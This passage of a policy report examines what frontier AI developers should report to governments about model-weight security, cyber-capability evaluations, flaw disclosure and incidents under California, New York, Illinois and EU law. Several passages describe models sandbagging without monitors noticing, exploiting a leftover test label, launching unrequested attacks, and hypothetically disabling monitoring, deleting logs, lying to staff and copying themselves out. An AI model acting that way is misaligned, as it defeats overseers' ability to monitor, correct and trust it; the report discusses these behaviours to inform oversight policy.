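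On staff screening, officials need to know which jobs require a background check, what the check covers, how often the company repeats it and whether contractors and cloud staff undergo it too. They do not need the results for named employees, which start to go out of date as soon as a check is finished, while a screening policy may last for years. Government could use this information to act on a suggestion from Mitch and colleagues that AI developers get more access to federal programmes for vetting personnel.

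Patching is the easiest of the four to measure. A developer could report how long it typically takes to install a supplier's fix after release, and the age of its oldest unfixed serious flaw, which can reveal neglect. Both figures can change within a month. The exact numbers would also help attackers, so they should go to government rather than the public.

A company can report a long list of security measures and still be poorly protected. Mitch and colleagues interviewed officials, AI specialists and security experts, and compared rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that detailed rules were easier to understand and enforce, but companies could comply with them without improving their security. Other regulators set a goal and required each company to explain in a security plan how its measures would achieve it. US rules for chemical plants, for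 example, named 18 goals, such as preventing theft, and let each plant choose how to meet them. This approach suits AI companies because their systems differ and change quickly, but it requires officials who can recognize a bad plan.

### Reporting a level of protection

A developer can also report which attackers it could stop. It can do this without listing any flaws by using the five security levels in RAND's 2024 study of model weights.

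| Level | Attackers whom the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | The same hackers when this developer is a top priority |

A RAND study identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The researchers estimated how feasible each attack would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and recommended a preliminary set of defences for each level of attacker. RAND hoped this would give developers and policymakers a shared language. A developer could tell a legislator, "We are at level 3 and expect to reach level 4 next summer",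 which would indicate who could probably steal the model while revealing very little about how to steal it.

A company can also easily exaggerate its level. If it has nine of the ten defences recommended for level 3, it will be tempted to claim the level, even though the missing defence may be the most important. The scale covers only theft of the weights, so a high level is no evidence that a company can keep its own models from attacking somebody else. The top of the scale is particularly hard to verify. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn level 5 into a standard for data centres, defines it as security that could "plausibly thwart" the most capable hackers' top-priority operations. Probably nobody can claim more than that, since ordinary testers cannot reproduce years of secret work by a foreign intelligence service.

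A security level is therefore a useful summary of a report but not an adequate substitute for it. The developer could publish its level and the date of the last assessment, but government would need the evidence behind the level, including which defences the developer lacks. Publishing a low level might attract thieves, but serious ones can find out in other ways, and newspapers have already printed anonymous estimates.

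### What happens to the reports afterwards

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to organize oversight of developers' security, each of which would produce a different flow of information. The most demanding is a new law that would require developers to register each high-risk model, submit a security plan for approval, report on risks every quarter and admit government testers. Officials could impose penalties and, ultimately, suspend a company's operations.

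A narrower option would require security plans and regular vulnerability scans only from developers that want to sell to the federal government. Developers could instead form a consortium that certifies its members and publishes a register of those that pass. Under the lightest option, cooperation would be voluntary, and government would offer threat intelligence and expert help. Mitch and colleagues rate the first option highest for security but worst for the burden on industry. They do not recommend any one option, because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects frontier AI to become.

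The case studies give some reason to doubt purely voluntary schemes. Some US electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary reliability standards, and the industry body that wrote them asked Congress for enforcement powers, which it received in 2005. But making a scheme mandatory did not guarantee that anyone used the information well. The office that enforces health-data security lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints and breaches rose. Officials overseeing chemical plants did not review their cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years.

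None of these industries changes as fast as AI, and a reporting scheme for a dozen developers would need far fewer staff than one for a million health-care organizations. The comparison still suggests that an agency should not collect weekly SBOMs from every developer if it has no staff to check them against the databases.

### The federal attempt of 2023 and 2024

The United States came closest to a general duty of this kind under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order instructed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful models that could endanger national security. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. That September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official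 journal.

The rule would have applied to a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California later adopted, and to the acquisition or development of a very large computing cluster. A company would have notified BIS by email each quarter of any such activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. BIS would have written the questions later, but the rule's text fixed four topics for them:

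- training activities, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect training "against sophisticated threats";
- who owns and possesses the model weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company did to improve on them and strengthen the model's security;
- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

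The rule defined a "red-team test" as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, such as harmful outputs, unexpected behaviour or openings for misuse, although the term can also mean a staged attack on a company. In its explanation, BIS named four subjects of interest: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence events, and self-replication. These are mostly tests of what a model can do. A penetration test of the developer's own network does not clearly fit the definition, and BIS's list does not mention known vulnerabilities or SBOMs. A company could therefore have described its security measures at length without reporting that testers had breached them.

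BIS could have closed that gap, because the rule allowed it to ask about more than the four topics. This flexibility partly addresses the complaint by Kolt and colleagues that the order never specified what a report had to contain. But it also meant developers would not have known in advance what to record, and the quality of the reports would have depended on how well BIS wrote its questions.

The burden looks modest. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds and estimated 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. In the Federal Register, BIS also promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, the law on which the rule relied. That law prohibits publication unless the president decides that keeping the information secret would harm national defence. BIS therefore justified the whole scheme by the needs of the defence industry,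 arguing for example that officials would learn which models were secure enough for military products. It hardly discussed harm to civilians, such as the danger a stolen model might pose to a hospital.

The comment period closed in October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from November. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing the instruction that BIS was carrying out. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

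### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which cover something close to the second of those four topics, the protection of the weights. A developer must follow its published framework and review it at least once a year. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with mediocre protection could comply by describing it accurately. The developer could also redact the most informative passages if it met the law's conditions for redaction, and it has no routine duty to send the full text to an official.

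European officials can expect more detail. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyber attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how a company can meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

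Under the code, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. By the time it puts a model on the EU market, it must give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models, a report that covers the goal, the security measures and how they achieve it. The report must also explain how far the measures match international standards or other guidance, and the code gives RAND's study of model weights, which proposed the security levels, as an example.

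In California, the public can read a developer's own account of its security, with the sensitive parts removed, while in the EU the AI Office receives a fuller account and the public gets at most a summary. The European approach is better for judging whether the defences would work, because an official can see the details and ask about them. Publication, however, lets employees, journalists and competitors notice when a company's account does not match what they know.

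Neither regime expressly requires a developer to hand over an SBOM, a list of unfixed flaws or a complete penetration-test report. The law firm Morgan Lewis's note *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7's guidance on SBOMs could help companies meet some duties under the AI Act, but following it remains optional. The Act lets the AI Office demand further documents from a developer, so the Office could obtain these records if it knew to ask for them. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

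## What should a report on a model's hacking ability contain, and who should see it?

Officials need to know how well a developer guards a model and how much damage the model could do if somebody stole or misused it. The main evidence of potential damage comes from cyber-capability evaluations. Developers usually publish the results as percentages, which are hard to interpret without knowing how the testers worked.

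OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Both tests require the model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A reader who saw only one of these scores would think Astra either a perfect hacker or one that fails more often than it succeeds.

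### The details that a score needs

Part of the gap comes from the tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), ExploitBench contains 41 flaws, all in one browser component, and gives credit for partial progress. ExploitGym contains 869 flaws in a much wider range of software and gives credit only for a complete attack. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.)

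Benchmarks also differ in their scoring rules, so a report has to state which rule the testers applied. In one ExploitBench task, Astra could not exploit the flaw that the testers gave it, so it recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that one. This apparently counted as a success, because ExploitBench gives full credit whenever the model takes control of the program. The same attack would have failed on ExploitGym, where an AI judge checks that the attack used the intended flaw. Both rules have some merit, and the argument for ExploitBench's is that a real attacker would not care which flaw worked.

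OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory of old flaws had inflated its perfect score, so it built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a consultancy's blog post, reports a score of 39% on that version. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI describes the new results as a rate of complete attacks, while the original test also gives credit for partial ones.

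A report should also identify the exact version of the model. Developers keep training a model after its first tests, so one name can cover several sets of weights. A hash of the weights would identify the set the testers used.

It is just as important to report whether the safeguards were on during testing. A test with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary customer could do with the model, while a test with them off estimates what someone who stole it could do. Refusals make these results harder to interpret, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. On one biology test in the Astra card, the model scored 63% as measured and 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Developers should report both figures for hacking evaluations too.

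Tools and computing power can change a result more than the choice of model does. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes stopping each attempt at its set of shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under this cap, and all six without it. The institute acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, and that without it success rates are too high to measure a trend.

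Comparisons with people can also be unreliable because some of the human times are estimates. The institute estimated, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. But it timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. A report should therefore separate measured times from estimates.

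Testers also need to explain how they handled cheating. In another of the biology tests, some early versions of Astra used a label that the testers had left in the software to work out how many right answers to look for. It is harder to detect when a model does badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, although OpenAI has mainly seen it when researchers told the model to do so. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and a report should explain how the testers checked that the model was trying.

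### A worked example: three of ten and six of ten

In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones and published the results, which are among the clearer ones available to the public. The table shows what a reader can learn from the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

| Detail | What the institute published |
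|---|---|
| Task | A 32-step attack, from first look to control of the whole network, with no active defenders |
| Model version | Mythos Preview, without a version number |
| Safeguards | Not stated |
| Tools | Network access; others not listed |
| Computing budget | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts | 10, of which 3 reached the end; 22 steps completed on average |
| Human baseline | 20 hours, an estimate |
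| Cheating | Not stated |

Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which finished six of ten attempts. It would be accurate to report that the success rate had doubled from 30% to 60%, but ten attempts are so few that the true rates could be far from these figures.

A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the results of a small number of attempts reasonably well. For *n* attempts, an observed success rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, the middle of the interval is (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*). The interval extends on each side of the middle by *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²). With three successes in ten attempts, the middle is 36% and the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. With six in ten, it runs from about 31% to 83%.

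The two intervals overlap a great deal. Even if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The institute would need roughly 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one. At 100 million tokens an attempt, few testers would want to pay for that, so officials will often have to work with small samples. They can do so sensibly only if the report gives the counts behind "30%" and "60%".

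Other evidence suggests that the newer version was better. It finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the earlier version had never finished it. The average number of completed steps is also useful because it includes progress made in failed attempts. On The Last Ones, the earlier Mythos averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

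Small differences between companies' scores should be treated with the same caution. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, which The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. An official who used these scores to rank the two models would be relying largely on chance.

A 30% success rate is more worrying if the attacker can keep trying, because ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. But nobody was monitoring the institute's networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. On a well-run network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and spoil the other nine. The institute therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it a way in.

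### The newest results

Astra's results are stronger and cover real products as well as simulations. OpenAI's experts gave it the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, told it to find unknown flaws, and offered no ideas. It could use the web and run up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

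OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its own safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Irregular, an outside company, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's conclusion, because the targets differed and Astra may have had less time or computing power in Irregular's tests. Readers cannot tell whether it did, because Irregular's public account gives neither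 the computing budget nor the number of attempts per challenge.

The same results also give some reason to doubt difficulty ratings. Irregular sorts its challenges by how hard it expects them to be, but Astra solved 39% of the "hard" ones and only 30% of the "medium" ones. A legislator told that a model "can now do hard tasks" should ask who rated the tasks and how.

A model's hacking ability is also different from its tendency to hack without permission, so a report that covered only ability would miss that tendency. On September 28, the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

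All these results go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, task length grows by more than half between two quarterly reports. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the trend. The institute also found that the best model with published weights trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. Officials who learn of a new hacking ability may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

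### Four routes to the reader

Information about a model's hacking ability can reach people outside the company in several ways.

| Route | Who learns the result | When | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Everyone | Usually on release day | The developer |
| Test by a government institute | The institute, and the public if it publishes | Sometimes before release | The institute, once the developer gives access |
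| Company promise to notify | Whichever government body the company chooses | When the company decides a threshold is near | The developer |
| US order of June 2026 | Federal security agencies | Up to 30 days before outside partners get the model | The agencies, if the developer takes part |

System cards are the most open way to report, and OpenAI's card for Astra contains much of what a specialist would want. But the company chooses the tests and the scoring. It also retires old tests, often for the good reason that its models have become too strong for them, and this makes trends harder to follow from one card to the next. A card published on release day also gives hospitals and utilities no time to prepare.

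A government institute can repeat tests and choose its own, so its results should carry more weight than the developer's, provided it tests the version the company actually uses. It needs to test more than once, as the Mythos case shows, where the AI Security Institute's first result was soon out of date. Government testing also carries risks. The institute reports that in one of its exercises, agents acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs.

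The value of a company's promise to notify a government depends largely on what triggers the notification. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the level more than three weeks later, at the start of September. A promise to notify officials only once a model had definitely crossed a threshold would have delayed the notification by most of a month, so "cannot rule out" is the better trigger. OpenAI told everyone at once in this case, and said before the release that it planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers at first. But another company could stay silent for longer or, like xAI, promise only that it "may" share information.

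President Trump opened the last of these routes on June 2, 2026, with an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with developers. They were also to develop a secret benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the NSA, which protects government networks and spies on foreign ones, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

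The length of access was a compromise. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models, though some members of Congress want to require review before release.

With access, agencies can run the model themselves instead of trusting the developer's numbers in a written report. But the order does not call for developers to hand over their own test results or to come back when further training makes the model stronger. Outsiders cannot check a secret benchmark, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warns that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling the public. Another firm, A&O Shearman, notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

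Developers may also feel they have little choice about taking part, even if participation is called voluntary, because the government has already intervened in model releases. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that by mid-July it had restricted an Anthropic release through export controls, which it later lifted, and had asked OpenAI to limit one of its own.

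Most evaluation results could safely be public if they come with the details listed above. Knowing that a model finished six of ten simulated attacks does not help anyone carry out a real one. The full records may contain working attack code, so they should go only to government testers who can store them securely and repeat the work. Kolt and colleagues would also send evaluations to competitors and independent experts, who could judge most of them from the scores, the methods and a description of what went wrong.

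### The coordinator proposed in 2024

None of these routes reliably gets a warning to the people who would have to act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by Joe O'Brien and five co-authors, proposes a government coordinator to pass such warnings on to defenders. Its role is loosely modelled on how security researchers report software flaws.

O'Brien and his co-authors identified four weaknesses in the American system at the time. Evaluations were unreliable, and experts disagreed about which abilities were dangerous. Companies and researchers had reasons not to report. The reporting rules under President Biden's executive order made the reports hard for the government to use. And for some newer risks, such as models that act on their own or deceive people, no agency was clearly in charge.

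Congress would choose the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report. Either Congress or the president would name a lead agency for each group of defenders. Developers would prepare response plans and accept reports from independent researchers, who may discover a hacking ability the developers missed.

The plan depends heavily on a clear definition of what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and his co-authors interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague duty, companies could file too many reports, for fear of being punished for leaving something out, or too few, for fear that a report outside the definition would have no legal protection. The paper cites the American hotline for child-abuse images, which has struggled with the reports it receives. The paper calls for a shared vocabulary for sorting reports by urgency, like the schemes security teams already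 use for software flaws.

The federal government has since built parts of this system and dropped others. The NSA is now responsible for judging how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, and the order creates a way to give selected defenders early access. But Biden's reporting requirement is gone, and the new scheme is voluntary. The threshold is secret, which makes it harder to establish a shared vocabulary. The order also assigns no office to warn, for example, a water utility that a new model can break into the control systems the utility uses. It creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, but not for information about models' abilities.

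### Flaws in other people's software

Evaluations on real products blur that distinction, because a model that passes has often found a flaw nobody knew about. OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench was supposed to use only known flaws, but Astra found and used two new ones. In another OpenAI test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, and the software's makers did not know about 21 of the 22 flaws.

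A report on such a test therefore contains two kinds of information that should go to different people. Anyone may see that Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, which is a measure of the model's hacking ability. The name of a vulnerable program and the location of its flaw are useful mainly to the person who can fix the flaw and to an attacker.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure keeps the details of a flaw between the finder and the maintainer until a fix is out. The finder should confirm the flaw is real before reporting it, and give users time to install the fix before publishing anything. Telling a government agency and five competitors on the same day as the maintainer would give spies six more places to steal the details from, without speeding up the fix.

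OpenAI and Irregular say they are following this practice with Astra's discoveries. OpenAI withheld product names and asked Astra to write a report and a proposed fix for each flaw it found in the browser and the operating system. The proposed fix helps the maintainer, who still has to check that it works and breaks nothing else.

There are reasonable exceptions. Some old programs have no maintainer, and some maintainers ignore their messages. If criminals are already using a flaw, users may need a warning before a fix exists, for instance so they can disconnect the affected machines. In these cases the finder needs help from an organization with wider contacts, such as CISA.

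### When there are more flaws than people to fix them

This process depends on maintainers keeping up. Many important programs are open-source, and Gold notes that the volunteers who often maintain them may lack the time and money to secure the code. In 2021, a flaw in one such program exposed hundreds of millions of devices. By June 2026, Anthropic claimed that one of its models had found thousands of vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

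Volunteers on a hypothetical project can check and fix four flaws a week. If a developer sends them 200 reports in one day, they will need 50 weeks to get through them. If the developer publishes everything after 90 days, about 50 flaws will have fixes, and anyone who reads the list could exploit the other 150. If half the reports are duplicates or mistakes and somebody removes them before the volunteers start, the work takes 25 weeks. If ten flaws are serious and the volunteers know which ones, they can fix those within three weeks.

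A developer that reports flaws faster than people can fix them should sort its reports before sending them, and should consider the backlog when deciding when to publish. It could also pay for some of the repair work. Some developers have delayed a model's wide release so that selected partners could patch their systems first, which helps those partners but not small projects outside the group.

Readers can learn little from Anthropic's "thousands" about how well any of this is going. A more useful public report would state how many flaws a model had found, how many a person had confirmed, how many the maintainers knew about, how many had been fixed, and how long the oldest serious one had gone unfixed. These figures would show whether the finder was helping or merely creating work, without identifying any vulnerable program.

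### The federal clearinghouse

The June order also instructed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with CISA and the NSA. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and promised to find and patch flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. An official told reporters that the clearinghouse would keep companies from duplicating work on the same flaws, and that engineers from industry and government would decide together which to fix first.

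The version CISA described in August sounds more modest. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found with AI, checks that they are real and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that pass become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to connect finders with maintainers. Anyone can submit a flaw there, even anonymously, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. In the hypothetical project above, this screening would remove the 100 useless reports but would not add volunteers.

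Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, and at its launch the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). That omission is serious because the office might hold details of thousands of unfixed flaws. The NSA's involvement is also a worry, because the agency hacks foreign networks and could use some of those flaws to do so. A developer can reduce both risks by reporting a flaw to the software's maintainer first and giving Gold Eagle full details only when the maintainer needs help or does not respond.

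Companies may also hesitate to contribute. Participation is voluntary. When Gold Eagle began, the law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. A source quoted by American Banker had seen no assurance that the flaws a bank reported would be kept from its regulators.

The government has not named the participating companies, although Anthropic has said it will join. The security company Chainguard has launched a similar system for open-source software, called Athena, with Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and others, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If several clearinghouses operate without comparing their lists, a maintainer could again receive several reports of the same flaw.

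Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organizations decide what to patch first. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, seems to see the task similarly. The legal note *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that he called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, and it accepts that organizations cannot realistically fix every flaw.

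## Which security incidents must already be reported, to whom and how fast?

In the United States, frontier developers can mostly choose whether to tell the government how well their models can hack, but California, New York and Illinois each require them to report a "critical safety incident". The EU requires the providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first of the three state laws and has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed with its own law in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The table draws on the statutes themselves, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI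 Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
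| Trigger | Discovering a critical safety incident | Determining that one has occurred, or having enough facts to reasonably believe it | Having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred | Learning that the model was involved in a serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; then updates and a final report |
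| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the same for 24-hour notices | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General; the same for 24-hour notices | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Required content | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether internal use was involved | The same | The same | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model and response; later, the causes |
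| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may forward reports within state government and to federal government | Exempt; officials may forward reports to other government bodies | Exempt; forwarding as in California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

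New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording, but their deadlines differ from California's by more than the table shows. Suppose an engineer notices suspicious activity and the company investigates for ten days before it is certain what happened. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the investigation ended, which would give it 25 days in total. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief, which might be on the second day.

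The state penalties apply only to large developers, those with revenues above $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so. Even for a large developer, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the EU, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026, and a company with annual revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

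The European deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signed it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The company must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company that did not sign must still report "without undue delay" under the Act itself, which does not set a number of days.

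### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states use the same definition. An event qualifies if it fits any of four descriptions:

1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
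4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The laws separately define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

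This makes the threshold very uneven. If a developer lost control of an agent that then shut down a hospital's lifts, and one visitor broke a wrist on the stairs, the developer would have to report it. The developer would probably not have to report the same agent stealing $900 million from banks without hurting anyone, because the loss is below $1 billion. It would have to report the theft only if the agent had also deceived it to avoid the developer's monitoring.

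Deception is the only one of the four descriptions that does not require harm, so it is the only one that could cover a near miss. For example, a model might delete the logs that its developer uses to monitor it and then try to copy itself to an outside server. The developer would probably have to report this even if the attempt failed, unless it had set up the situation to test whether the model would deceive it. A model's lie about having finished a programming task is unlikely to qualify, since the lie must show a greater risk of a catastrophe.

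The 24-hour rule applies only when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so it doesn't cover every emergency. If a developer learned that criminals planned to use its stolen model against a hospital the next day, it would seem to have no duty under these laws to warn the police, because nobody had yet been hurt and no model had deceived anyone. Most companies would presumably call the police anyway, but an emergency rule should clearly cover this case.

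### Why stealing a model may not count

This part of the definition covers unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of weights "that results in death or bodily injury", so a theft that injures nobody falls outside it. A lawyer might argue that the final words apply only to exfiltration, which would make unauthorized access reportable by itself but would still exclude such a theft. That reading would be odd, because a company would have to report an intruder who looked at the weights but not one who took them.

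The omission is less likely to have been a drafting accident because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident differently in its protections for employees who report dangers. That second definition covers access to weights that results in death, bodily injury, "or damage to, or loss of, property". Courts usually assume that legislators mean something different when they use different words in the same law. However, the wider definition does not require the company to report anything. It only determines which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents.

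A developer's lawyers would also have to consider whether a theft could qualify as a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The weights of a leading model might well be worth more than $1 billion, and SB 53 counts intangible property. There are several problems with this argument:

- The loss must arise from an incident in which the model itself does something, such as carry out a cyberattack or evade control. When a person copies the weights, the model does nothing.
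- The developer still has its own copy after the theft, so it may have lost secrecy but not the property itself.
- Much of the financial damage might appear as a fall in the value of the company, and the law excludes losses in the value of equity.

The argument is stronger if the model copies itself to a machine outside the developer's control, because it has then evaded control. The developer would still have to show a loss of more than $1 billion, unless the model used deception to get out. On the most natural reading, then, state law does not require a developer to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, even if a foreign intelligence service stole the company's strongest model.

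A large developer can create a stricter duty for itself in its published safety framework. If it promised there to report every theft of model weights to California within three days, breaking the promise would violate the law and could lead to a fine. But the developer can remove the promise, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The changes to the law now being discussed might not close this gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in that summer and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could compromise another organization's confidential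 information. This would address attacks by models on outsiders, but not necessarily the theft of a model from its developer.

### How little a report must contain

When an incident does qualify, the developer can comply by reporting very little information. For example, a hypothetical report could read: "On February 3, 2027, a model we use internally switched off part of our monitoring and gave our staff a false account of what it had done. The incident qualifies because the model deceived us to avoid monitoring, outside a test of such behaviour, and because this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk."

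These two sentences would satisfy all three laws, but they omit almost everything an official would want to know next: which model was involved, which systems it could reach, whether it is still running, how staff noticed, and whether another company's model might do the same. None of the three laws requires a developer to list the affected organizations or explain what it has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but does not have to.

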